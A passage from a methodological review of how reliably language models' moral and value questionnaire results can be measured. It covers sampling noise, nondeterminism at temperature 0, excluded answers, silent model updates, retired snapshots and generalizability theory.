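Model family accounts for 96 percent of the variation in the logarithm of R, while size shows no systematic effect. Costa and colleagues therefore suspect that robustness comes mainly from post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a text predictor into an assistant. The comparison can't rule out differences in how providers run their models, but a later experiment supports the role of training. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) gave four models further training on computer code. R fell by 60 percent on average when the code was secure and by 75 percent when it was insecure. The original GPT-4o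 never gave the same item ratings four or more points apart under the same persona. After training on insecure code, it did so for 109 of 3,000 pairings of persona and item.

For five OpenAI models, Costa and colleagues calculated how R changes with temperature. R falls steeply as temperature rises, but the curves don't cross between 0.3 and 1.3, so the same models remain the most stable. On the smaller models, results from fifty actual runs per item at temperatures of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 agreed well with the calculated curves.

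### Test–retest reliability on the vignettes

Oliver and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. They had six models rate the same 90 vignettes in five sessions within five hours. If V is the variance between vignettes in their underlying ratings, and E is the variance between repeated ratings of the same vignette, then

ICC = V / (V + E).

An ICC of 1 means that the vignettes' ratings relative to one another stay the same across sessions, and 0 means that repeated ratings are unrelated. The version they used ignores uniform increases or decreases in ratings between sessions, so it measures the pattern of ratings and not their level.

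| Model | Cronbach's α, all vignettes | ICC, all vignettes | ICC, loyalty | ICC, purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| Claude | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Grok 3 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Mistral | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The first two columns of figures describe the same data. The ICC is the reliability of one session, and α is the reliability of the average of all five. With five sessions, α = 5 × ICC / (1 + 4 × ICC), so GPT-4's ICC of 0.77 corresponds to an α of 0.94. A paper that reports only α can therefore make single answers look steadier than they are.

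Gemini's very low ICC for loyalty, 0.05, has two possible causes. Its ratings may have varied widely from session to session, or it may have rated nearly all the loyalty vignettes alike. If the variance between sessions (E) is 0.25, the ICC is 0.80 when the variance between vignettes (V) is 1.0, but only 0.17 when V is 0.05. The average for a foundation can also be stable when single ratings are not, because it combines ratings of about 15 of the 90 vignettes.

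These ICCs reflect more than random sampling. Oliver and colleagues put the vignettes in a different order in each session and entered them in a chat window, where earlier answers can influence later ones. They report a temperature of 0, but they used the public chat websites, which generally don't let users set it. The ICCs therefore measure how repeatable the whole procedure was, and a study that sent each vignette separately might get higher ones.

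### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

According to Anthropic's API reference, a repeated prompt may produce different text even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes this to the way servers group requests.

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each step, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users together, in a batch whose size depends on how busy it is. With a different batch size, the software may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the logits slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one ranks highest, and the model then continues from a different token.

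Thinking Machines Lab asked the open model Qwen3-235B to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers switched to software whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

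A questionnaire rating at the start of a reply is much less likely to change between identical runs than a long text. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran the same prompts 50 times on several open models while varying the other requests in the batch. About 90 percent of the token probabilities they tracked moved by less than 0.01 percentage points. The large movements came where a token had a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. A rating with a 99 percent probability is therefore stable, but an item split 51 to 49 between "1" and "4" could score 1 on one day and 4 on the next. Ratings are more likely to change when the prompt asks for an explanation first, because the explanation can differ between runs.

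Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random draws, doesn't solve this. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed controls the sampling but not the arithmetic on the server. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), researchers sent OpenAI's service thousands of requests with fixed seeds and still found occasional differences, concentrated at a few points in the text. Researchers who run an open model themselves can remove the problem, but this slows the model down, by an average of about 34 percent according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

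In practice the effect on short answers is small. Didenko and colleagues ran each scenario 30 to 50 times on 20 models at temperature 0, and the models' self-consistency ranged from 91.7 to 100 percent, with a median near 99.5. Repeated runs at this setting also add almost no information. Didenko and colleagues estimated that the 6,000 to 11,000 answers from each model typically carried as much information as about 227 independent answers, or roughly one per scenario.

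### A repeatable answer can still be misleading

Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against changing the temperature just to reduce variance. Didenko and colleagues recount an example with true-or-false questions in which lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raises the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4. These numbers fit a test on which the model's probability of answering "true" ranges from 0 to 1 and is distributed in proportion to its size, so that 0.8 is twice as common as 0.4. The average probability, which is the expected score at temperature 1, is then 2/3. At temperature 0, the model always answers "true" when the probability is above one half, as it is for three-quarters of the questions.

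They also quote a rise in the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, which holds if probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the average stays at one half. Because the MFQ-30 has only six items per foundation, the higher variance makes a profile depend more on which items the questionnaire includes. Two teams could get the same extreme score at temperature 0, and both would overstate a mild preference.

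### Discarded answers

Unusable replies rarely occur at random. Suppose a model answers "1" in 30 of 100 runs and "4" in the other 70, for a mean of 3.1. If the software discards 20 of the low ratings because it can't parse the explanations that come with them, the remaining 80 answers average 3.6. The profile then reflects only the replies that followed the format.

Nunes and colleagues began with four models and published results for two. They set a different temperature for each model after what they call "unsystematic" preliminary tests: 0.85 for Claude 2.1, 0.95 for Gemini Pro and Llama 2, and 1.2 for GPT-4. The differences in variability between GPT-4 and Claude may therefore be partly due to the settings. Anthropic currently limits temperature to 1, so the models could not all be run at 1.2.

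They dropped Llama 2 because it repeated the questions in its answers and ran out of space. They discarded 197 of Gemini Pro's 200 conversations, mostly because the replies contained the wrong number of answers, and dropped that model too. Neither decision is evidence about the models' values. Ji and colleagues scored Llama 2 with simpler answer formats.

Claude produced 99 valid conversations out of 100 when the questionnaire came first, but only 59 when the vignettes came first. After the invalid conversations were excluded, 63 percent of the combined results came from questionnaire-first conversations, in which Claude's questionnaire answers never varied.

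For GPT-4, the text reports 18 discarded conversations, while the table of valid ones implies 11. In the other seven, GPT-4 failed an attention check by giving a 0 or 1 to the statement that it is better to do good than bad. This check may also remove conversations in which GPT-4 rated everything low, which would raise the remaining averages.

Exclusions matter less when they are rare, as in Didenko and colleagues' data, where about 1.8 percent of the English answers were unusable. Filling many of the gaps with each item's most common answer changed Kendall's W, the agreement between model rankings, by no more than 0.005. Costa and colleagues used a stricter rule and dropped a persona from a model's results if any item lacked a valid rating. Their stability figures for different models therefore don't always cover the same personas.

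### Run-to-run noise compared with differences between papers

Costa and colleagues' stability figures allow an estimate of how far two repeats of one study would differ. If the six items behind an MFQ-30 foundation score vary independently and by similar amounts, the difference between the two repeats' scores has a standard deviation of s × √(2 / 6k), where s is the standard deviation of one rating and k is the number of runs in each repeat.

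| Model, temperature 0.1 | s | Typical gap, ten runs each | Typical gap, one run each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

The true gaps are probably somewhat larger, because a few undecided items can account for most of the variation, but they are still far smaller than the other recorded differences. In Aksoy's data, GPT-3.5-Turbo's loyalty score differs by 1.6 points between English and Spanish. Reversing an answer scale has moved average answers by a fifth of the scale, or one point on the MFQ-30. Random variation between runs can't plausibly explain the two conflicting profiles of GPT-4o mini.

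Random variation between runs can explain why nearly tied scores swap order. Llama 4 Maverick scored 2.62 on loyalty and 2.67 on authority. If those were its true averages, a ten-run repeat would reverse the order about one time in nine, and a single run about one time in three.

Noise also grows with temperature. At a temperature of 1.2, the invented item from the softmax example has a standard deviation of 1.35. If the answers to all six items in a foundation varied that much, two single-run scores would typically differ by about 0.8, as much as Costa and colleagues' average difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Putting all the items in one conversation increases the noise, because the answers then tend to rise and fall together. With the average α of 0.81 that Nunes and colleagues found for GPT-4's questionnaire answers, a score from one conversation would have a standard deviation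 about 1.75 times that of a score from six independent answers. Averaging over more than 180 conversations, as they did, removes most of that noise but not any shift caused by the temperature itself.

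## Models that change under the same name, and successive versions

The system behind a model name can change between two studies, and two dated versions of GPT-3.5 gave different answers to more than a quarter of opinion questions. When the service stays the same, a chatbot's judgments change less over a month than they differ from those of another company's chatbot. None of the studies that followed models over time used the MFQ or the PVQ, so they measure how much answers can change but not how much any published value profile has changed.

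### Four kinds of change

Researchers query a model either through an API, which lets their software send requests to a named model, or through a public chat website. Four kinds of event can change the answers they get.

| Event | What changes | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Silent update | The system behind a fixed name, without an announcement | One dated snapshot's answers shift and stay shifted, by more than repeated runs on one day differ |
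| Moved alias | The snapshot that a general name points to | The alias gives new answers, while the earlier snapshot, called by its date, still gives the old ones |
| Announced version | The model, which gets a new name or date | The two versions answer the same prompts differently on the same day |
| Changed chat interface | The instructions, tools or choice of model on a chat website | Answers on the website change, while the same snapshot's answers through the API do not |

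Most of these checks need a control that is still available when the check is run. A researcher who suspects that an alias now points to a different snapshot can call the earlier one by its date, but only while the provider still offers it. Chat websites are the hardest case because they seldom show which snapshot is in use. Models may also be retired from them and from the API at different times. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept it in the API, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

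### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) made the first clear measurement of how models change under the same name in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They ran the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.1 on eight tasks, including a set of 1,506 multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls.

The March version of GPT-4 answered 97.6 percent of the poll questions (about 1,470), and the June version answered 22.1 percent (about 330). The March version's response to a question about the future standing of the United States was that the country would become less important. The June version's response was that the question was subjective and that the model had no personal opinions.

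The March and June versions of GPT-3.5 both answered almost every question, but 27 percent of the answers changed between them. Two runs of the March version disagreed on 2.8 percent of the questions, and two runs of the June version on 7.0 percent, so randomness explains only a small part of the change. A value profile might still have stayed about the same, because answers that move in opposite directions cancel out in an average. Chen and colleagues counted changed answers but did not calculate scores for particular values.

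GPT-4's refusals also depended on the prompt. The June version, gpt-4-0613, refused most questions under one template, but Nunes and colleagues later used a different template with the same snapshot and obtained valid questionnaire and vignette answers in more than 180 of 200 conversations.

A template can also work on one version and fail on the next. In a test on prime numbers, an instruction to reason step by step raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6 to 84.0 percent. The June version stayed at 51 percent because it did not follow the instruction and gave only an answer. In another test, GPT-4 had to give its answer in square brackets in a set format. The March version followed the format 99.5 percent of the time. The June version did so 0.5 percent of the time because it capitalised the first letter. Software that required the exact format would have discarded nearly all of the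 June replies, even though a person could read them easily.

Chen and colleagues compared two dated snapshots that OpenAI offered at the same time, so this was like comparing announced versions and not strictly a silent update. The results still show how much could change for someone who called "GPT-4" without a date when OpenAI moved the alias from one snapshot to the other.

### An alias that moved

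From 5 March 2023, *ChatLog* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2023) sent the same 1,000 questions to the alias gpt-3.5-turbo every day, three times each, at the default temperature. It measured the share of words in each answer that also appeared in a reference answer.

| Period in 2023 | Average share of matching words | Standard deviation between days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 23 March | 0.282 | 0.0035 |
| 24 March to 9 May | 0.297 | 0.0020 |
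| 10 May to 27 June | 0.296 | 0.0019 |
| 28 June to 14 August | 0.246 | 0.0015 |
| 15 August to 2 October | 0.246 | 0.0016 |

The average changed abruptly on 24 March and 28 June and stayed almost flat in between. The June drop was more than 25 times the usual day-to-day variation. OpenAI announced new snapshots on 13 June and, according to Tu and colleagues, moved the alias about two weeks after releasing a new version. The date of the June drop is therefore consistent with a moved alias.

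The smaller jump in March is harder to explain. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, which lists models the company has retired or plans to retire, includes no GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshot between those of 1 March and 13 June. The jump may therefore have come from an unannounced update to the model, but a change elsewhere in the service would look the same in these data.

Word overlap does not measure values, but the pattern matters for comparing studies. If models change in steps, studies a week apart can use different systems and studies three months apart can use the same one, so the time between studies is a poor guide to how much the model has changed.

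### Five chatbots over thirty days

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) provides the most detailed record of recent changes. From 13 September to 12 October 2026, Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations two sets of questions through their public websites, twice a day and always in a new chat. The configurations were Mistral's chatbot, Google's Gemini Flash 3.6, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings.

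The chatbots rated the long-term effect of 40 actions by American presidents from −5 to +5 and the benefit of 15 imagined reforms from 1 to 5, for a total of 16,500 judgments. These ratings are not value scores, because the chatbots were told to assess consequences based on evidence. But like value scores, they are answers to contested questions on a fixed numerical scale.

Three changes in the services showed up in the answers. In the table, "strength" is the average distance of the action ratings from zero.

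| Service | When | Visible sign | Change in the judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Six days between 18 and 24 September | A different reply when asked for its knowledge cutoff | Reform ratings from 3.67 to 3.41; action ratings of zero from 2.1 to 4.6 percent |
| Mistral | From 27 September | A renamed menu option, and a missing one the next day | Strength from 3.20 to 2.50; confidence in action ratings from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5 |
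| Claude Opus 5, high effort | Five days between 15 and 21 September | None | Strength from 2.80 to 2.04; ratings of zero from 0.3 to 8.0 percent |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum effort | The same five days | None | Strength from 2.89 to 1.97; ratings of zero from 2.5 to 14.3 percent |

The evidence for the Sonnet change is strong because Vasilyev sorted the days by the cutoff date in the model's answers, not by its judgments. On 22 September, in the middle of the episode, both the cutoff date and the length of Sonnet's comments returned to normal for one day. A model's statements about itself are unreliable, but here the stated cutoff changed together with the ratings. The ratings of presidential actions changed only slightly, so the change affected some parts of the questionnaire much more than others.

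Vasilyev chose the five unusual Opus days by looking at the ratings, which makes a large difference less surprising. To correct for this, Vasilyev also compared all the days before the release of Opus 5.5 on 22 September with all the days from that date on. The first group included four normal days, but 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly. Results at the two effort settings also rose and fell together (r = 0.93 over the month), which suggests that the cause was something they shared.

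Only the Mistral change has a documented cause. The company was moving users to a new chat interface in stages. Its release notes described the move but did not name the model behind the new interface, so the model, its instructions or both may have changed. For Opus, Anthropic has published only one version of the system prompt (the standing instructions that a chat website gives the model), dated July, so no documented edit explains the episode. The website data cannot show whether Anthropic changed the model or something else.

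Apart from these changes, the ratings were fairly steady. Vasilyev measured the average gap between two ratings of the same presidential action.

| Comparison | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Same chatbot, same day (Claude and Gemini) | 0.27 to 0.39 |
| Same chatbot, 25 days apart (Claude and Gemini) | 0.46 to 0.62 |
| Different chatbots, same day | 0.67 to 0.88 |
| The two Opus settings, same day | 0.38 |

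Part of the gap between runs on different days comes from item order. Vasilyev shuffled the items every day but kept the same order for both runs on a day, and the gap was 0.08 to 0.20 wider for runs one day apart than for runs on the same day. Over the next 24 days it grew by another 0.06 to 0.14, about 1 percent of the scale. Mistral was the exception, with a gap that reached about 1.0, mostly because of the single change on 27 September.

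The ranking of the administrations was more stable than the ratings themselves. Ratings averaged over the month put the four administrations in the same order in all five configurations. During the Opus episode, ratings moved towards zero for every administration. A similar change in a value questionnaire would flatten the profile but might not change the order of the values.

### Longer series

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) covered more models over a longer period in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*. They put more than 12,000 questions to twelve models almost daily from July to November 2024. Vasilyev's summary of their results describes both gradual drift and sudden steps, some of which match known updates while others have no known cause. Near-daily data make it possible to distinguish drift from steps, whereas measurements taken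 only in July and November would show the same total change in either case.

Vasilyev also describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues (2026), who questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude every week for 36 weeks. The models' political answers drifted slightly to the right, often when a new version came out, and the models hedged more over time. The timing suggests that much of the drift came from new versions rather than slow change within one version. The increased hedging could also explain part of the shift, because a model that usually leans left will look less left-wing when it gives more neutral answers.

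*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) gives a baseline for moral questions. When the researchers sent Claude identical prompts two to four weeks apart, 97.5 to 98.8 percent of the answers agreed. A GPT model's answers agreed 85.6 percent of the time across runs only days apart, which the researchers attributed to its noisier answers. If 14 percent of answers differed between runs, that would therefore be strong evidence that Claude had changed, but not that the GPT model had.

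### A reported reversal in GPT-4o

A dated snapshot is supposed to stay fixed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports that the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 reversed its behaviour between May and June 2026. If that is right, even the results of a paper that names its snapshot may not be reproducible.

In Liu's experiment, which did not use a value questionnaire, a software agent answered tasks using one of eleven prompting strategies. GPT-4o judged the answers in pairs, and the agent came to use the winning strategies more often. Liu measured how much training on one type of task changed the strategies the agent ended up with on another, where 0 means no effect. In eight runs in May, the average was 1.18 in one direction and 1.09 in the other. In June, it was exactly 0 in all eight runs. Liu concluded that a silent update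 was the only plausible explanation.

The eight exact zeros suggest instead that no usable verdict reached the agent, for instance because the service returned errors or the software could not read the replies. Under Liu's procedure, every verdict changes the agent's preferences, whether the strategy wins or loses, and the agent picks its strategies partly at random. Even a judge whose verdicts had changed or were inconsistent should therefore produce small differences between runs. Elsewhere in the paper, Liu excluded another set of GPT-4o results as a data artifact because they too were exactly zero.

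A second problem is that both batches reached OpenAI through an intermediary, api2d. On 27 June, Liu repeated the test on the same named snapshot through another service, with five runs for each of two versions of the procedure. The effect returned, with averages between 0.95 and 1.25. Liu takes this as proof that the May result was real and that the June zeros came from an update. But a temporary fault at the intermediary or in the software would be a simpler explanation, because a silent update would have had to be reversed within weeks.

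This is weak evidence for a silent update, though one remains possible. The raw June replies could have shown whether GPT-4o was still giving readable verdicts, and same-day requests to OpenAI and api2d could have shown whether the intermediary was at fault.

### Announced versions

Comparing announced versions is easier because researchers can run them side by side. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models mark 977 Brazilian student essays from 0 to 1,000, three times each, and fixed the main hypotheses before collecting data. The models included five pairs of older and newer versions.

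| Older and newer version | Change in average mark | Correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 and 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 and 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 and 0.56 |
| Amazon Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 and 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 and 0.53 |

All five changes are larger than chance would produce. They go in different directions, and Sonnet became more lenient with one new version and much harsher with the next. The correlations with human marks hardly changed, so the newer versions ranked the essays about as well as the older ones but used a different part of the scale.

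The vignettes, like essay marking, require a model to grade something on a scale, although essay marks do not measure values. A shift of 133 points is 13 percent of the marking scale, or about half a point on the 0-to-4 vignette scale. If a newer model rated violations of every foundation half a point less wrong, it would be unclear whether it had become more tolerant or was just grading more leniently. A change confined to one foundation would be better evidence of a change in values.

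*The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three successive releases in each of four lines of open models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). It used 200 questions from each of five tests of truthfulness, social stereotypes and safety, and averaged scores over three templates. From one release to the next, scores moved up or down by an average of 8.0 percentage points, compared with about 2.2 points expected from random variation in an unchanged model's answers. Scores fell in nearly half of the comparisons.

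The model lines differed widely around this average. In the published scores, Mistral changed by an average of 3.7 points per step across its three releases, and Qwen by 11.3. On a test of stereotypes, Qwen rose from 40.7 to 65.0 percent, then fell to 43.0. Some steps also involved a larger model, and one of the two steps for Yi compares a 6-billion-parameter model with a 9-billion-parameter one released at the same time. The average still stayed well above 2.2 when Fan and colleagues left out any one line or test.

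Unlike a value questionnaire, these tests have right answers, or at least answers the researchers count as right, so a higher score can reflect greater ability. The study supports the narrower point that results for one release should not be assumed to hold for the next, even when both share a family name.

Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, compared three 70-billion-parameter Llama releases on 14 pairs of psychological questionnaires. They showed a model one real person's answers to one questionnaire and had it fill in the other as that person. After doing this for 40 people, they checked whether the two sets of scores correlated as they do in a panel of 2,058 people.

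| Release | Pairs where the correlation had the right sign | Average error in the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 13 of 14 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 | 13 of 14 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.3 | 10 of 14 | 0.40 |

The newest release did worst, but three pairs account for the gap in the second column, and Lee and Wang call the exact ranking only indicative. The result also concerns how well a model imitates other people, which could change while the values it expresses without a persona stayed the same.

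The most direct evidence on values is still Han and colleagues' comparison of three GPT-4o snapshots, in which the snapshots' value rankings correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. Those snapshots span only six months. Moral profiles looked conservative for GPT-3 and liberal in later work, which suggests that changes may be much larger over longer periods, but the studies behind those profiles also used different methods.

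### Snapshots that no longer exist

By early December 2026, no GPT-3.5 or original GPT-4 snapshot was available through OpenAI's standard API. OpenAI had scheduled the last ones for shutdown on 23 October, and its mid-November list of upcoming shutdowns no longer included them. The table shows how this affects studies of moral judgments and values.

| Model | Studies that used it | Shutdown date |
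|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | Park and colleagues | 4 January 2024 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March and June 2023 | Chen and colleagues | 13 September 2024 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Chen and colleagues | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Ji and colleagues | 28 September 2026 |
| gpt-4-0613 | Chen and colleagues, Nunes and colleagues, Ji and colleagues | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Han and colleagues | 23 October 2026 |
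| GPT-4.1 Nano | Costa and colleagues | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4o, August and November 2024 | Han and colleagues | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4o mini | Aksoy, Costa and colleagues | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini | Costa and colleagues | 14 January 2027 |

Once a snapshot is gone, other researchers can still rescore saved replies or correct an error in the analysis, but they can't try a second template, measure test–retest reliability or check whether a surprising result recurs. Nunes et al. and Ji et al. tested the same GPT-4 snapshot with different methods, and nobody can now run both methods on it to see how closely the results agree.

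Replacement models solve the problem only until they are retired too. OpenAI recommended gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in place of text-davinci-003, then scheduled the replacement for shutdown on 28 September 2026. Himmelreich used o3-mini and o3 in place of o1-mini, but o3-mini has since reached its shutdown date and o3 is due to follow on 11 December 2026.

The list also helps narrow down why the two profiles of GPT-4o mini conflict, neither of which was reported with a snapshot name. OpenAI's retirement pages name only one dated snapshot of the standard text model, gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18, so a moved alias is an unlikely explanation. The remaining explanations are differences in the questionnaires or templates, or an unannounced update to the model. Until 14 January 2027, anyone with API access can run both procedures on that snapshot and compare the results.

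OpenAI announced the January shutdowns on 14 October, which left only three months to replicate studies on those models. The same page gives six months as the minimum notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires less. A user on the OpenAI Developer Forum complained in a thread title that the shutdown came "without required notice". OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but few academic groups are likely to replicate a questionnaire study that way.

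Other hosts set their own retirement dates. Microsoft's *Model retirements*, a list for its Azure cloud service, gave separate dates for the same OpenAI snapshots in 2025, so a model may disappear from one service before the other. Model names can also be confusing. A developer replying to *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's forum about the 2026 shutdowns, pointed out that the list named the alias gpt-4-turbo but not the dated snapshot the alias refers to.

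### Models that researchers can download

Anyone can download the weights of Meta's Llama models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Meta cannot change or withdraw a copy that a researcher has already downloaded, so Oh and Demberg could repeat Takemoto's procedure on Llama 2 7B. Researchers can still check the published profiles of Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 in the same way, but not those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

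A model's name is still not enough to identify it. "Llama 3 70B" and "Llama 3.3 70B" are different models, and the publisher of a download page can replace the files on it. Fan and colleagues therefore recorded the exact revision of every file they used. Lee and Wang recorded only public release tags and acknowledge that an exact repeat would need checksums, short codes that are calculated from a file's contents and change if the contents do.

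The software that runs the file also matters. Fan and colleagues compressed every model to 4 bits per parameter and used a different number format for Gemma because the usual one made two Gemma releases unstable. Han and colleagues used an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 70B. So two teams can start from identical files and still run slightly different systems, although they can find and remove the difference if both describe their setup.

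Open weights lose much of this advantage when a researcher uses them through someone else's service. Sunkavalli ran every model, including the two Llama versions, on Amazon's Bedrock platform and notes that the measured changes reflect both the model and the software that serves it. Midway through the study, the platform stopped serving Claude Sonnet 4 to Sunkavalli's account, which showed up when all twelve essays in a fixed test set came back unmarked. Sunkavalli could not complete the missing English-language part of the study for Sonnet. With a Llama model, Sunkavalli could have downloaded the weights and continued elsewhere, after checking on the test essays that the marks had not shifted.

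## How much of the disagreement each source explains

Nearly every published paper differs from the others in template, snapshot, temperature and scoring, so comparing the papers cannot show how much of their disagreement comes from each. In experiments that varied such sources separately, repeating the same prompt usually removed little of the disagreement. Prompt wording, the choice of items and the scoring often accounted for more of it, in proportions that varied by task. No study has yet measured these proportions for MFQ or PVQ profiles.

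### Why comparing papers is not enough

The two conflicting profiles of GPT-4o mini differ in ways that may combine at least four effects of unknown size: the questionnaire, the template, the temperature and a possible change in the model. Each gap between their scores is a single number, so it cannot be divided among these effects. A third paper would provide another gap, but it would also use another template, which would add another unknown effect.

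If every research group writes its own template, no statistical method can separate the effect of the template from the effects of everything else that group did. Separating them requires testing several templates on one snapshot and several snapshots with one template. Kirgis tested many models with one template, which shows how the models differ under that template but not how much another template would change their results.

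### Splitting the variance

Generalizability theory divides the variance of a score among its sources. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972 for tests of people, and *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) applies it to ratings by language models. The researcher first decides what the scores should distinguish, such as models, and which conditions to treat as interchangeable, such as templates that word the same question differently. Each set of interchangeable conditions is called a facet. In a single study, the researcher collects scores under many combinations of these conditions and estimates a variance component for each facet. The researcher can then calculate how precise a different design would be, such as one with more templates and fewer runs.

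In the simplest version, a model's score on one foundation is

score = μ + t + s + r,

where μ is the average over all acceptable templates and snapshots, t is the shift due to the template, s the shift due to the snapshot, and r the random deviation of a single run. If a paper averages over nₜ templates, nₛ snapshots and nᵣ runs in total, and a second paper independently does the same, the variance of the difference between their scores is

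Var(difference) = 2 × (σₜ²/nₜ + σₛ²/nₛ + σᵣ²/nᵣ).

The factor of 2 is there because both papers contribute error. If they use the same snapshot, its shift is the same in both scores and cancels, so the middle term disappears.

The following example is invented. On the 0-to-5 scale, let the template variance be 0.09, the snapshot variance 0.04 and the single-run variance 0.16.

| What each paper does | Variance of the difference | Standard deviation |
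|---|---|---|
| One template, one snapshot, ten runs | 2 × (0.09 + 0.04 + 0.016) = 0.292 | 0.54 |
| The same with a thousand runs | 2 × (0.09 + 0.04 + 0.00016) = 0.260 | 0.51 |
| Ten runs, each with a different template | 2 × (0.009 + 0.04 + 0.016) = 0.130 | 0.36 |
| Ten templates, and both papers use the same snapshot | 2 × (0.009 + 0.016) = 0.050 | 0.22 |

A single run has the largest variance of the three sources, but after ten runs it contributes only 11 percent of the total, while the template contributes 62 percent. Adding 990 runs therefore barely helps, whereas spreading the original ten over ten templates requires no extra runs and cuts the standard deviation by a third. If the differences follow a normal distribution, two papers using the first design would be more than half a point apart about 35 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent for the last design.

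Two papers could also agree closely because they copied the same template. If they also use the same snapshot and ten runs each, the standard deviation drops to 0.18. But if the template inflates the loyalty score by half a point, it will do so in both papers.

The invented run variance is high for low temperatures. With the run-to-run spread that Costa and colleagues measured for GPT-4o, a foundation score would have a single-run variance of about 0.002, so even the first ten runs would make little difference.

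### What the formula assumes

The calculation treats the two papers' templates as independent draws from one pool, and does the same for their snapshots. Real papers agree more than the formula predicts because researchers borrow templates from each other and successive snapshots have much in common. The calculation also treats runs as independent, which is wrong when multiple questionnaires share one conversation or when temperature 0 returns the same answer every time.

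A stronger assumption is that the effects add up, so that a template shifts every snapshot by the same amount. GPT-4 responded differently to instructions in March and June 2023, which is one reason to doubt this. If a template's effect depends on the snapshot, the formula needs an extra variance inside the brackets, divided by nₜ × nₛ. Setting this variance to 0.05 raises the standard deviation for the first design from 0.54 to 0.63. The extra term remains when papers share a snapshot, unless they also share their templates.

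Temperature should be treated as a fixed effect, not a random one. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compares it to a dose because researchers choose it and the same choice pushes scores in the same direction each time. If two papers' temperatures move a score 0.4 points apart, the typical (root-mean-square) gap in the last row of the example rises from 0.22 to 0.46, and more runs or templates don't reduce it. A difference in scoring rules works the same way.

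### Errors in level and errors in ranking

Because a uniform shift changes score levels but not the ranking of models, generalizability theory has two reliability measures. If V is the true variance between the things a researcher wants to tell apart, R the error variance that reorders them, and L the error variance that moves them all together, then

generalizability coefficient = V / (V + R) and dependability coefficient = V / (V + R + L).

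The first suits rankings and correlations, and the second suits levels, including comparisons with human averages.

In Kishore's simulated data, three language models grade 120 requests written by learners of English, using four wordings of the instructions and five runs of each. Repeated runs of one model with one wording agree closely (Krippendorff's α between 0.91 and 0.94). But a single rating has a generalizability coefficient of only 0.74 and a dependability coefficient of 0.67, because another acceptable model or wording would have given different grades. Using five runs raises the generalizability coefficient to 0.78, while using four ratings from two models and two wordings raises it to 0.88.

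Adding repeats can have the same diminishing return in real data. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis by Žatuchin in which increasing the number of repeats from one to 20 raised the generalizability coefficient from 0.347 to 0.365. If repeats enter that calculation as in the formulas above, even an unlimited number would raise the coefficient to only about 0.37.

### Measured components

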